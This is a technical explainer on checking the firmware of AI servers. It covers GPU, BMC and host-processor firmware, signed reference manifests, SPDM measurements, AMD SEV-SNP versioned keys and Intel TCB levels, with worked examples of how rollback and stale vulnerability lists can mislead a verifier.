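# Reference values and vulnerability assessment for firmware in AI training and inference hardware

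## The firmware in an AI server and what a verifier needs to know about it

Firmware is the software that controls a hardware component from below the operating system. In an AI server, the kind of machine companies use to train large models and run them for users, the graphics processors (GPUs), the switches between them, the network cards, the host processors, the drives and even the power supplies each run their own firmware. Anyone who can replace a component's firmware can change what the component does, and programs running above it may be unable to detect the change.

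Companies often rent GPUs in someone else's data centre, and they may want proof of which firmware the GPUs run before sending anything valuable there. To make this possible, hardware vendors publish reference values, which are the values a device should report when its firmware is in a known-good state. A separate program, the verifier, compares the device's signed report with these values. A match identifies the firmware but does not show that it is safe, because vendors keep finding flaws in versions they have already released. The verifier therefore also needs vulnerability assessment to determine which known flaws affect that version.

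*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of security in NVIDIA's H100 GPU, points out that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the GPU processes them. This includes users' inputs and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Firmware that leaked this memory would expose its contents despite any encryption on the disks and the network. Altered firmware could also return wrong results or spoil a training run without an obvious failure. A government that wanted to check what a data centre's chips were computing would have to rely on records that the same firmware helps to produce. NVIDIA promotes attestation, the whole procedure of reporting and checking, for training on personal data, for inference with business secrets and for protecting the models themselves.

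### The parts that run firmware

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a typical eight-GPU server. It contains eight B300 GPUs, two NVSwitch chips that connect them to one another, two Intel Xeon host processors, eight ConnectX-8 network cards and two BlueField-3 cards for storage and management traffic. It also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Other makers sell similar servers. The one in Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) combines NVIDIA's eight-GPU B300 board with Xeon processors and the same two families of network card.

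NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* (August 2026) lists 21 firmware entries for this one model, 15 for the motherboard side and 6 for the tray that carries the GPUs. Each has its own version number, the numbering styles have little in common, and no one can tell from the number alone whether a version is safe. The VBIOS, the image on a GPU board that starts and configures the GPU, was at version 97.10.7E.00.03, the NVSwitch at 35.2014.5112 and the BMC at 01.01.44.

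Two important pieces of firmware have no entry of their own in that list because they reach the hardware by other routes. One is the firmware that comes with the GPU driver. The other is the host processor's microcode, the low-level code that governs how the processor carries out instructions.

| Firmware | Supplier | Where the image sits | Usual route of an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU: VBIOS | NVIDIA | Memory on the GPU board | GPU-tray package, through the BMC |
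| GPU: system processor firmware | NVIDIA | Driver files on the host | A new driver, which loads it at every start |
| GPU switch (NVSwitch) | NVIDIA | GPU tray | GPU-tray package, through the BMC |
| Network card (ConnectX) | NVIDIA | The card | A tool on the host (ConnectX-7) or the GPU-tray release (ConnectX-8) |
| Host processor: microcode | Intel | BIOS flash memory or operating-system files | A BIOS update, or a load by the operating system |
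| System BIOS | Server maker | Flash memory on the motherboard | Motherboard package, through the BMC |
| BMC | Server maker, sometimes with an outside firm's code | The BMC's own storage | The BMC's network interface |

The server's smaller parts bring in more suppliers. The B300's PCIe switches, which route traffic between the processors and other components, come from Broadcom. For the older generation, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists signal-repeating chips from Astera Labs, network adapters from Intel and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. AMI supplied the BMC code on earlier DGX servers, and several other vendors' products used the same code, according to SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors*.

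The company that distributes a firmware image may also differ from the one that wrote it. Supermicro tells customers whose H100 boards run GPU firmware older than version 1.1.2 to install that version before any later one, and to request the file from Supermicro support. A verifier that wants reference values for a whole server therefore has to deal with several companies, some of which may not publish any.

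Most updates pass through the BMC. It can install firmware even when the server is switched off, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, and this also makes it an attractive target for attackers. For the H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* has the administrator update and restart the BMC first. The BMC then installs one package on the motherboard tray and another on the GPU tray. The administrator later updates the ConnectX-7 cards with a tool on the host, and updates the drives and the TPM, a security chip, last.

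New firmware does not start running as soon as it is installed. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, resetting the BMC activates new BMC firmware, while new BIOS and GPU tray firmware requires a cold restart of the whole system. New firmware for the external roots of trust, small chips that check other chips' firmware, activates only after someone cuts the mains power. Until then, the stored version can differ from the running one, so a record of what an administrator installed is poor evidence of what the machine is running.

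The GPU System Processor (GSP) handles much of the GPU's initialization and management. Its firmware files come with the driver and carry the driver's version number, which is 575.64 in the example in NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The driver loads these files onto the GPU at every start. The VBIOS, by contrast, is stored in memory on the board, and the GPU reads it before any driver loads, as the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes. Upgrading the driver therefore changes the GPU's firmware without writing anything to the board. A verifier needs both the GSP firmware version and the VBIOS version to describe a GPU's firmware state.

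Microcode is harder to track. Intel makes it, and the processor loads a copy from the server's BIOS flash memory at each start. According to Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance*, the operating system can also load a newer version, either early in its own start or later, while the server is running customers' work. A restart generally clears the microcode, and the sequence begins again. Two servers with an identical BIOS can therefore run different microcode, and the version on a single server can change within a day.

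### How a device proves what it runs

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a formula computes from a file or any other data, however large. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash, and if the formula is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A *measurement* is usually a hash that a device computes from a piece of its firmware or a configuration setting.

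A signer creates a *digital signature* for a piece of data with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but it is not evidence of the data's quality.

The verifier still has to know whose public key it is, which it learns from a *certificate chain*. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The signer's key has its own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts. Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the H100's chain. The lowest is for the key that signs the GPU's reports. The next is for a unique identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture, and the remaining three are for the provisioner, the model and NVIDIA's root. The verifier uses its own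 copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

*Secure boot* checks firmware signatures inside the machine. A small program in permanent memory checks the first piece of changeable firmware before it runs, and each piece then checks the next. In NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations (which include the H100 and B300), this process begins in a dedicated security processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver gives that processor the location of the first image, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If they are valid, the processor starts the image, which then verifies and loads the main GSP firmware. Secure boot blocks forged firmware, but an old image with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature and will run unless the device also enforces a minimum version.

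Secure boot gives an outsider nothing to examine, so the device also produces an *attestation report*, a list of its measurements with a signature that can be traced to its hardware. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's report has room for 64 measurement records and includes data that identify the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier can use those versions to fetch the right manifests, which are signed files of reference values for particular releases, and compare each measurement with its reference value.

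### Who takes part

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, named the parties, and most later work uses those names. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the device under examination the *attester* and its report *evidence*. The *verifier* appraises the evidence under a policy set by the verifier's owner. A *reference value provider*, typically the manufacturer, supplies the known-good values. An *endorser*, also typically the manufacturer, vouches for things the device cannot prove about itself, for instance that its signing key exists only inside genuine hardware. The *relying party* receives the verifier's result and decides what to do with it.

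In one machine learning use case, a manufacturer puts an encrypted model on a customer's device and does not want the customer to see inside the model. The device sends evidence to the manufacturer's service, which releases the decryption key only if the evidence passes. The service is the relying party. A relying party can be as strict as it likes, so it might accept a slightly outdated GPU for test data but refuse the same GPU for its best model.

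One company can hold several of these roles. In NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview*, the customer's software collects evidence from the GPU, an NVIDIA service supplies the reference values, another NVIDIA service makes the comparison, and a third reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. A customer can run the comparison on its own machine instead, but the reference values still come from NVIDIA. The check therefore gives reasonable protection against a dishonest data-centre operator, but much weaker protection against a mistake or a break-in at NVIDIA.

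The operator is the main suspect. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the adversary controls the host and may write a different VBIOS to the GPU, gain access through the BMC, move GPUs between customers' virtual machines, or remove them.

A server is also what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, one whose trustworthiness depends on appraising every part. Their example is a large router in which one main module gathers evidence from the others and passes it on. Good reports from eight GPUs give a verifier no evidence about the BMC on the same machine.

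### Four questions about a server's firmware

To decide whether to trust a server's firmware, a verifier needs to find out four things. Tools and vendors often combine them into a single pass or fail result, which hides a lot of information because each requires a different kind of evidence.

1. **Is the device genuine?** The certificate chain answers this. It shows that the report comes from real hardware by the stated maker, and which individual device that is.
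2. **Is its firmware a published release?** The verifier compares the measurements with the vendor's reference values. A match means that the device reports the same firmware the vendor released.
3. **Does that release have known flaws?** Here the verifier needs the vendor's security bulletins or some equivalent, and they have to be up to date.
4. **Was the change to it declared?** A declared update is one that the vendor or operator announced to the verifier before or when it took effect. To recognise an undeclared one, the verifier must have kept the device's earlier reports and a record of the announcements.

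Vendors often release firmware with known flaws. Release 1.5.00 of the B300's GPU-tray firmware fixed three vulnerabilities that NVIDIA lists in release 1.4.30. Their catalogue numbers date from 2019 and 2021, so the flaws were registered years before NVIDIA shipped the release that contained them. Firmware can also go from current to known to be vulnerable while it sits unchanged on a server. NVIDIA's August 2026 package contained BMC version 01.01.44. The next version in NVIDIA's change log, 01.02.08, fixes a vulnerability with a 2026 number, which 01.01.44 presumably has.

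A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a company rents a server whose GPUs run VBIOS version 5.1. In May the vendor releases 5.2, which fixes a vulnerability that let the host read GPU memory. The operator announces and installs the update, and the next reports match the reference values for 5.2. In August one GPU's report matches the reference values for 5.1 again.

The certificate chain for that GPU still leads to the vendor's root, so the device is genuine. Its measurements match the reference values for version 5.1, so the firmware is a published release. A verifier that made only these two checks would pass the GPU, even though the vendor's bulletin lists 5.1 as vulnerable and nobody announced a change.

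A technician may have replaced a broken GPU with a spare stored since spring, or someone with control of the host may have restored the old firmware to exploit its vulnerability. The device's identity certificate helps to tell these cases apart. A new identity is consistent with a spare, while the same identity as in July means that someone, for whatever reason, wrote older firmware to the same GPU. The verifier can make this comparison only if it kept the July report.

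## 2011 to 2022: From BIOS measurements to signed manifests

In April 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines for protecting a computer's BIOS against unauthorised changes. That December it released a draft companion on detecting changes that get through, SP 800-155, *BIOS Integrity Measurement Guidelines* (Regenscheid and Scarfone, 2011). In it, NIST called on makers of office desktops and laptops to publish the values that their firmware should produce. NIST never issued a final version and retired the draft in October 2024. By then the draft's guidelines had gone to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for hardware security.

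### Measurements with nothing to compare them with

Computers could already record hashes of their BIOS, but administrators had trouble interpreting them. Regenscheid and Scarfone reported that machines of the same make and model produced different values, even for parts of the BIOS that should not vary. An unfamiliar hash does not show what changed, and the cause might be a new release, a changed setting or malware. Without a known-good value, which they called a golden measurement, an administrator could not easily tell a compromised BIOS from an authentic one. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), describes the same requirement for small connected devices, where the verifier has to know which memory states are possible.

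The draft made three kinds of information mandatory for vendors:

- **Reference measurements of the BIOS code.** These had to be as fine-grained as the vendor's own updates. A vendor that updates BIOS modules separately would publish a value for each module.
- **A way to record a baseline of the configuration settings.** The settings include the boot order and which ports are on.
- **Facts about the measuring process.** Examples are how early in the start-up it begins, whether hardware or software protects the stored values, and whether the machine can lock the BIOS memory against writing.

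A vendor cannot know how each customer will configure a machine, so the customer's administrator records the golden measurements for settings during initial setup. This baseline can reveal later changes, but it would include any earlier tampering. Regenscheid and Scarfone also kept serial numbers, passwords and clock values out of the main configuration measurement, because these would give two identically configured machines different hashes.

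The comparison works much as it does for a GPU today. The verifier sends a random number, and the machine signs that number together with its measurements. The verifier checks the signature, checks the number to rule out a replay of an old report, and then compares the measurements with the golden ones. Regenscheid and Scarfone wrote that a machine matching an older set of golden measurements still needed remediation, and that some values could be known signs of malicious activity.

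### What a manifest contains

Vendors also needed a standard file format for delivering these values. An XML format had existed since November 2006, and Regenscheid and Scarfone pointed vendors to it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024) has since replaced it. It defines the information that every manifest needs, while separate specifications for particular kinds of device define the details of the file format.

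| Part of the manifest | Required information |
|---|---|
| Product | Name, version, a unique identifier and a revision number for the manifest |
| Issuer | Name and role of the organisation that created the manifest |
| Platform | Manufacturer's name, its registered number and the model |
| Format | The detailed specification that the file follows, and its version |
| Payload | At least one item, with its hash |
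| Signature | Algorithm, a pointer to the signer's certificate and the signature itself |

The underlying format is the SWID (software identification) tag, an ISO standard for keeping inventories of software. NVIDIA later chose it for its GPU manifests. The Trusted Computing Group gives a worked example for a small connected device with two firmware files. The tag names the product and its version, then lists each file's version, size and hash. The larger file is version 01.00 and has 15,400 bytes. A verifier checks the tag's signature, then compares the hashes the device reports with the two in the tag. The tag takes up about 3,000 bytes in XML and 884 in a compact encoding.

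The payload can hold either the reference values themselves or the hashes of separate files that contain them. With hashes, the signature on the main file, the *base manifest*, also protects the separate files, because changing one of them would change its hash.

A manufacturer that builds other companies' parts into its product can include or reference their manifests in its own. The component makers' signatures stay intact, and the manufacturer's signature covers the whole collection. For an AI server with firmware from half a dozen companies, a verifier could then start from a single manifest, provided that each company publishes its own.

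The signature does not show that the firmware is safe, and the information model has no field for known flaws or for a security version number.

### How one manifest replaces another

The maker issues a *primary* manifest when it first installs firmware on a product. Other organisations may later make changes that affect the measurements, such as a reseller adding a component or a customer's IT department setting a BIOS password. Whoever makes the change can issue a *supplemental* manifest signed with their own key.

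When the maker releases a firmware patch, it issues a *patch* manifest with the new hashes. This manifest also contains the previous manifest's identifier, a hash of that entire file, and a label for the relationship between the two, such as "patches" or "supersedes". A verifier can follow these links backwards to reconstruct the declared sequence of changes. The hash of the previous file prevents anyone from substituting a different one.

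However, manifests link only to earlier manifests. The maker signed the old manifest before its successor existed, so the old file cannot refer to the new one, and its signature stays valid after the new one appears. A verifier that holds only the manifest for VBIOS 5.1, the vulnerable release in the earlier example, will keep passing GPUs with 5.1 until it gets information about 5.2 from another source. An optional timestamp in the signature lets a verifier reject manifests above a certain age, but age is only a rough indication of whether a newer release exists.

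A larger upgrade can break the sequence of manifests, because the maker issues a new primary manifest that does not have to link to the previous one and may even reuse its identifier. The maker also decides whether a release counts as a patch or an upgrade. To have a complete history, a verifier therefore needs to keep its own record of the manifests it has received.

To find the right manifest, a verifier can check the PC's boot log, which may include an entry with the manifest's identifier. The Trusted Computing Group still calls this entry the "SP800-155 event", after NIST's retired draft.

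### Numbered measurements from each component

A BIOS measurement covers only one piece of firmware on the host. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets GPUs, network cards and other components report measurements of their own firmware. DMTF, an industry association that sets systems management standards, had released a work-in-progress version of the specification by May 2019, according to Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec* (2019). DMTF published version 1.2.0 in December 2021, and the protocol became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, in February 2026.

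An SPDM device divides its measurements into numbered blocks. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, version 1.4.0 (2025), lets the verifier, or a program acting for it, ask how many blocks there are and then request one by number or all at once. The device returns each block with its number, a code for the type of measurement, and the value. To get a signature, the verifier includes a random number in its request, and the device signs the exchange, including the requests. If an update is waiting to take effect, the verifier can also ask for the values the device will have afterwards. This helps when the installed and running firmware differ, because the verifier can obtain both sets of values.

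Three of the block types are especially useful for identifying firmware:

| Block type | What the verifier can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware hash | Whether the code is exactly the code behind a reference value | Whether an unfamiliar value is newer, older or malicious |
| Version number | Which release the device reports, and so which manifest to fetch | Whether the code really is that release |
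| Security version number | Whether the firmware meets a minimum security level | Which release it is |

Suppose release 5.1 has security version number 6. Release 5.2 fixes a vulnerability, so the vendor raises the number to 7. Release 5.3 only fixes a fan control fault, so the number stays at 7. Each release has a different hash, so a verifier that relies on hashes needs a new reference value for each one. A verifier that requires a security version number of at least 7 rejects 5.1 and accepts both later releases without new data, although it cannot tell them apart. This works only if the vendor raises the number when it should, and only for flaws the vendor has found and fixed.

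Altered firmware might keep the original's version number and security version number. Its hash would still differ, as long as the part of the device that computes the hash is sound. A verifier therefore has good reason to check the hash even when both numbers look right.

DMTF does not prescribe a format for version numbers. It also lets device makers decide what measurement blocks 1 to 239 mean, so block 3 might be a firmware hash on one card and a configuration setting on another. In NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, which covers the network cards in the B300 server, block 1 is a version number, block 2 is a firmware hash and block 3 is a hash of configuration settings. NVIDIA gives block 1 the type code for firmware configuration, although SPDM has a separate code for version numbers. A verifier that looked for the version by its type code would miss it, so it needs the maker's description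 of the blocks. NVIDIA's list also marks which blocks appear in its manifest, which uses the newer CoRIM format.

### A comparison with three blocks

A hypothetical network card can run in Ethernet or InfiniBand mode, two ways of connecting servers. The maker permits both, so the card's manifest lists two hashes for the configuration. The hashes here are shortened to four characters.

| Block | Contents | Permitted values | Monday's report | Thursday's report |
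|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware hash | a41c | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Configuration hash | 77e0 (Ethernet) or 9b52 (InfiniBand) | 9b52 | 3d08 |
| 3 | Security version number | 7 or higher | 7 | 7 |

The card passes only if every block passes, and block 2 passes if it matches either of its permitted values. Monday's report meets all three conditions, but Thursday's fails, only on block 2. The firmware has not changed, but the card now has settings the maker did not list, so the operator should check the configuration before reinstalling anything.

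If Thursday's value had been 77e0, the card would have passed even though someone had switched it from InfiniBand to Ethernet. Each additional permitted value lets another change pass the comparison, and only a verifier that had kept Monday's report would detect it.

### One combined hash or several separate ones

Many computers combine their measurements instead of reporting each one separately. Regenscheid and Scarfone give the usual formula. The computer keeps a protected register R, which starts at a fixed value, and updates it for each component:

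R(new) = H( R(old) ‖ H(component) )

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. For three components A, B and C, the steps are:

1. R1 = H( R0 ‖ H(A) )
2. R2 = H( R1 ‖ H(B) )
3. R3 = H( R2 ‖ H(C) )

Only R3 remains in the register at the end, but it depends on all of the components and on their order. One small piece of protected storage is therefore enough for any number of components.

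Suppose the vendor updates B. H(B) changes, which changes R2, which changes R3. The old reference value for R3 no longer matches, even though A and C are unchanged. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the new R3 doesn't show which component changed, or whether more than one did. With separate blocks, only B's value would differ from its reference.

Combined hashes also make reference values more work to publish. If each of three components has two permitted versions, separate blocks need six reference values and a combined hash needs eight. NVIDIA lists 21 firmware entries for the B300 server, and two permitted versions of each would require 42 separate values or more than two million combined ones (2 to the power of 21).

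A log solves most of this. Regenscheid and Scarfone required the computer to record each measurement that goes into the register. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result equals the signed value of R3. An altered log would give a different result, so the log needs no special protection. If the values match, the verifier can compare each entry with the reference value for that entry, as it would with separate blocks. SPDM also has a block type for combined hashes and a way to request the corresponding log.

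With separate values, a verifier that pools the permitted values from several manifests could accept a new version of A alongside an old version of B, a combination the vendor may never have tested. A combined hash would match only if the vendor had approved that combination. A verifier can get the same protection with separate values by requiring them all to match a single manifest.

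## 2018 to 2026: AMD and Intel tie processor firmware versions to keys and known flaws

A customer who rents a protected GPU also depends on the firmware in the server's host processor. The customer's program and the GPU driver run in a virtual machine on that processor, and data passes through the virtual machine's memory to and from the GPU. The data-centre operator controls the *hypervisor*, the program that runs the virtual machines, which can normally read all of their memory. AMD and Intel therefore make processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor cannot read and can prove to the customer that the encryption is on.

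Firmware inside the processor manages those keys. An operator who can run flawed firmware there may be able to read the customer's data and the keys that protect the connection to the GPU, even if every GPU measurement matches its reference value.

A verifier therefore needs the version of the processor's firmware, but firmware under an attacker's control can report any version number. AMD and Intel now issue certificates for particular firmware versions, so firmware that reports a false version number does not have the key certified for that version. Intel also publishes signed lists that link version numbers to known flaws.

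### AMD's first design: one key for the life of the chip

AMD presented Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016. The Platform Security Processor, a small processor on the same chip as the CPU cores, holds the encryption keys and runs firmware that AMD has signed. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) analysed this firmware on the Naples generation of AMD's Epyc server processors.

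The customer downloads a certificate for the chip's attestation key from AMD. After checking it, the customer sets up an encrypted connection to the security processor, which returns a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory. If the hash is correct, the customer sends the key that unlocks the virtual machine's disk.

Buhren and colleagues found a flaw in how the security processor's operating system checked signatures on other firmware. They used it to load altered SEV firmware, read the security processor's private memory and extract the attestation keys of three chips. AMD had already released a corrected version, but the chips accepted any version with a valid AMD signature, so an operator could reinstall the flawed one.

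AMD could have blocked the old versions by switching to a new signing key. Researchers had reported flaws in this firmware in 2018, but Buhren and colleagues found no sign of a switch when they examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers. A switch would not have been enough anyway, because of how the chip produced its attestation key:

attestation key = KDF( fuse secret )

KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way formula that turns a secret into a key. The fuse secret is a 32-byte number that AMD burns into each chip. Because the fuse secret was the formula's only input, the key was the same under every firmware version, and an extracted key stayed valid for the life of the chip. SEV let customers demand a minimum version of its programming interface, but the SEV firmware enforced this requirement itself, and an altered copy could report any version.

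Buhren and colleagues described three attacks:

- **Faking SEV.** A provider with a key from any SEV chip could run the customer's virtual machine on an ordinary server, and all of the customer's checks would succeed.
- **Posing as another server.** Providers often move virtual machines between servers. An administrator with an extracted key could pose as the destination and decrypt the memory that the real server sent. The real server's firmware could be free of flaws.
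- **Turning on debugging.** An administrator could roll the customer's server back to the flawed version and load SEV firmware that ignored the customer's ban on debugging. The researchers installed firmware of this kind.

They concluded that no software update alone could protect the Naples processors from a dishonest provider.

### A separate key for each firmware version

Buhren and colleagues also proposed a design in which the attestation key depends on the versions of two pieces of firmware:

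1. S1 = KDF( version of the security processor's operating system, fuse secret )
2. S2 = KDF( version of the SEV firmware, S1 )
3. attestation key = KDF( S2 )

Boot code in the chip's permanent memory performs the first step and then blocks further access to the fuse secret. It reads the version from the signed header of the firmware image, so an attacker cannot change the version without invalidating the signature. Flawed firmware can still leak a key, but only the one for its own version.

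AMD's next design, SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), follows the same principle. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) dates AMD's white paper on it to January 2020. In AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the chip derives its signing key from its own secrets and a set of security version numbers. On Milan and Genoa Epyc processors, these cover the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SNP firmware and the microcode. The newer Turin generation adds a fifth number. The microcode number is the lowest on any core, so one core with old microcode lowers it for the whole chip.

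AMD's version differs from the 2019 proposal in one respect. Newer firmware can also compute the keys of older versions, which lets it recover secrets that an earlier version protected. A chain of hashes can provide this property:

secret for version 6 = H( secret for version 7 )

Firmware at version 7 can therefore compute the secret for version 6, but firmware at version 6 cannot compute the one for version 7.

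Suppose version 6 has a flaw that version 7 fixes, and an operator rolls a server back to version 6 and extracts the signing key. The operator can use this key to sign false reports for version 6 or below. A verifier that requires version 7 checks the signature against AMD's certificate for version 7, and it does not match. The version number is therefore much stronger evidence than one the firmware merely reports, because only version 7 or later can compute the key that backs it.

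To get the right certificate, the verifier or the operator sends AMD the chip's hardware identifier and all the version numbers. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD's server then generates a certificate that lists each version number and is valid for seven years. AMD also lets customers fetch certificates for version numbers higher than those of any released firmware, so they can prepare for an update.

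The certificate does not indicate whether a version is safe. Buhren and colleagues had suggested that AMD could stop issuing certificates for versions with known flaws, but the error conditions listed in AMD's specification do not include such a refusal. The verifier's owner has to read AMD's security bulletins and work out which minimum version numbers to require.

This protection also depends on the chip's ability to distinguish genuine firmware from forgeries. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in AMD's signature check for microcode.

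### Current, committed and reported versions

AMD's SNP firmware records three versions so that an operator can try new firmware before giving up the option to roll back. The *current* version is the one running, the *committed* version is the one the operator can still return to, and the *reported* version determines which key signs attestation reports.

In AMD's example, a server starts with firmware 1.51.1 and the hypervisor provisionally installs 1.51.21. Suppose these releases have security version numbers 6 and 7.

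| Step | Current | Committed | Number behind the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server starts with 1.51.1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The hypervisor provisionally installs 1.51.21 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| The hypervisor commits the update | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The hypervisor sets the reported version to 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

During the provisional period, the server runs the corrected firmware but signs with the older version's key, because the operator can still undo the update. The firmware rejects a switch to any version other than 1.51.1. The commit command prevents a rollback to the previously committed version, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation.

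In the last row, the operator has chosen a lower number. AMD allows this so that an operator can install new firmware at once but wait to use the new key until customers have the new certificate. The hypervisor cannot choose a number higher than the current version, because the chip can compute keys only for the current version and earlier ones. As long as the firmware is genuine, the server is therefore running at least the version tied to the signing key. A verifier that sees the number drop from 7 to 6 cannot tell from the key alone whether someone rolled back the firmware or only changed this setting.

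The hypervisor can also replace the firmware while virtual machines are running. A virtual machine that started under flawed firmware may have lost its secrets before the update, so the firmware separately records which version was current when the virtual machine was created or moved to the server.

Since version 1.54 of the firmware interface, published in November 2022, a cloud company can use a signing key that AMD derives from a secret for that company instead of one for the chip. The key still depends on the firmware version, but it no longer identifies an individual processor. A verifier that wants to compare a server's report with earlier reports from the same server therefore loses a useful piece of evidence.

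### Intel's TCB levels

Intel's equivalent for virtual machines is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). TDX relies on the attestation system Intel built for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older technology that protects small sections of a program, called enclaves. Intel calls the signed attestation report a *quote*.

Like AMD, Intel issues certificates for particular sets of security version numbers. It also publishes a signed file for each processor type, called TCB Info, that assesses these versions, which AMD's certificates do not do. The file lists *TCB levels*, each with a set of minimum security version numbers, a date, a status and, where relevant, identifiers of the security advisories on which the status is based. NVIDIA handles flaws in GPU firmware differently, partly by revoking certificates.

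A level for SGX has 16 component numbers and one more for the enclave that certifies the platform's signing key. A level for TDX adds another 16, although many are unused. In a sample file from Intel, seven of the first 16 numbers are above zero. One is for microcode that the BIOS loads early, and another is for microcode that the operating system loads later. Three are described only as "BIOS", so an operator with a low number there would need more information to find the outdated part.

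To find a platform's status, the verifier follows these steps:

1. Read the processor type from the platform's certificate and get the TCB Info file for that type.
2. Start with the first level in the file, which has the highest requirements.
3. Compare every security version number of the platform with the minimum for that level. If any number is too low, move to the next level.
4. Stop at the first level whose every minimum the platform meets, and take its status, date and advisories.
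5. If the platform meets no level, treat it as unsupported.

Let p(j) be the platform's number for component j, and let m(i, j) be the minimum for that component at level i. The result is the smallest i for which p(j) ≥ m(i, j) for every j.

For newer versions of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines, the verifier also looks up the module's status in a separate part of the file. The enclave that signs quotes has its own file and status. *dcap-qvl*, an open-source library for checking quotes, takes the worse of the platform's and enclave's statuses and combines their advisories.

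Intel uses seven statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform meets the latest requirements in the file |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the protected software may need changes to avoid a flaw |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but the platform may need different settings |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but both of these may be necessary |
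| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a security update |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks an update and may also need different settings |
| Revoked | The platform is not trustworthy |

In its guide to writing verifier policies, Intel describes UpToDate as meaning that no known security advisories apply. Under the narrower definition in the TCB Info file's specification, a later advisory rules out UpToDate only if Intel currently enforces the fix through attestation. A platform can therefore be UpToDate while it has a flaw that Intel has published but whose fix Intel does not yet enforce, so the narrower definition is safer for a verifier to use.

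### How one component lowers the result

The following hypothetical file contains microcode, a loader that starts the TDX module, and the module itself. Advisory X describes a flaw in the microcode, and advisory Y describes a flaw in the loader.

| Level | Microcode | Loader | TDX module | Date | Status | Advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 | March 2026 | UpToDate | None |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | September 2025 | OutOfDate | X |
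| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | March 2025 | OutOfDate | X and Y |

A server has microcode 7, loader 3 and TDX module 5. It fails levels 1 and 2 because its loader is too old. It meets every minimum at level 3, so it gets that level's status of OutOfDate, date of March 2025 and advisories X and Y.

Two of the three components are fully current, but the loader alone determines the result. The server gets both advisories, even though microcode 7 fixes flaw X, because the advisories apply to the level as a whole. To find out which flaws remain, a verifier also has to compare the components' individual numbers.

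Dates can be similarly coarse. Intel's sample file contains two levels that differ only in the number for the certifying enclave. The higher level requires at least 11 and is dated November 2021, while the lower requires at least 5 and is dated January 2018. A platform at 10 would match the lower level and receive the 2018 date, no matter how recently its operator had updated it.

### An old list with a valid signature

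After fixing a flaw, Intel issues a new set of TCB levels in a process it calls a *TCB recovery*. Intel's guide for operators, *Infrastructure Setup*, gives a target of two recoveries a year. If the fix is in the BIOS, the operator has to install it, restart each server, register the server with Intel again and fetch new certificates. A large cloud company cannot do this overnight. Intel's *sgx attestation technical details* explains that an immediate change to "out of date" could deny service to a large share of users, so Intel allows a grace period.

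During this period, Intel offers two versions of the file. The "early" version is usually available on the day Intel discloses the flaw. The "standard" version usually follows 12 months later. A verifier that does not specify a version gets the standard one.

The table shows the effect on the example server, assuming that Intel disclosed the relevant flaws on the dates of the lists. Intel numbers each set of levels.

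| List | Minimums for UpToDate (microcode, loader, module) | Result for the server with 7, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 41, March 2025 | 6, 3, 5 | UpToDate |
| 42, September 2025 | 6, 4, 5 | OutOfDate, advisory Y |
| 43, March 2026 | 7, 4, 5 | OutOfDate, advisories X and Y |

In June 2026, the early version would be list 43 and the standard version list 41. A verifier with the default setting would find the server UpToDate nine months after Intel disclosed the loader flaw. The server's numbers, the quote and all the signatures would be the same with either list.

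Checking the file's expiry date does not solve this, because Intel sets the expiry to 30 days after the download and keeps issuing the standard version with new dates. A copy of list 41 downloaded in June 2026 would appear current even though its contents were 15 months old.

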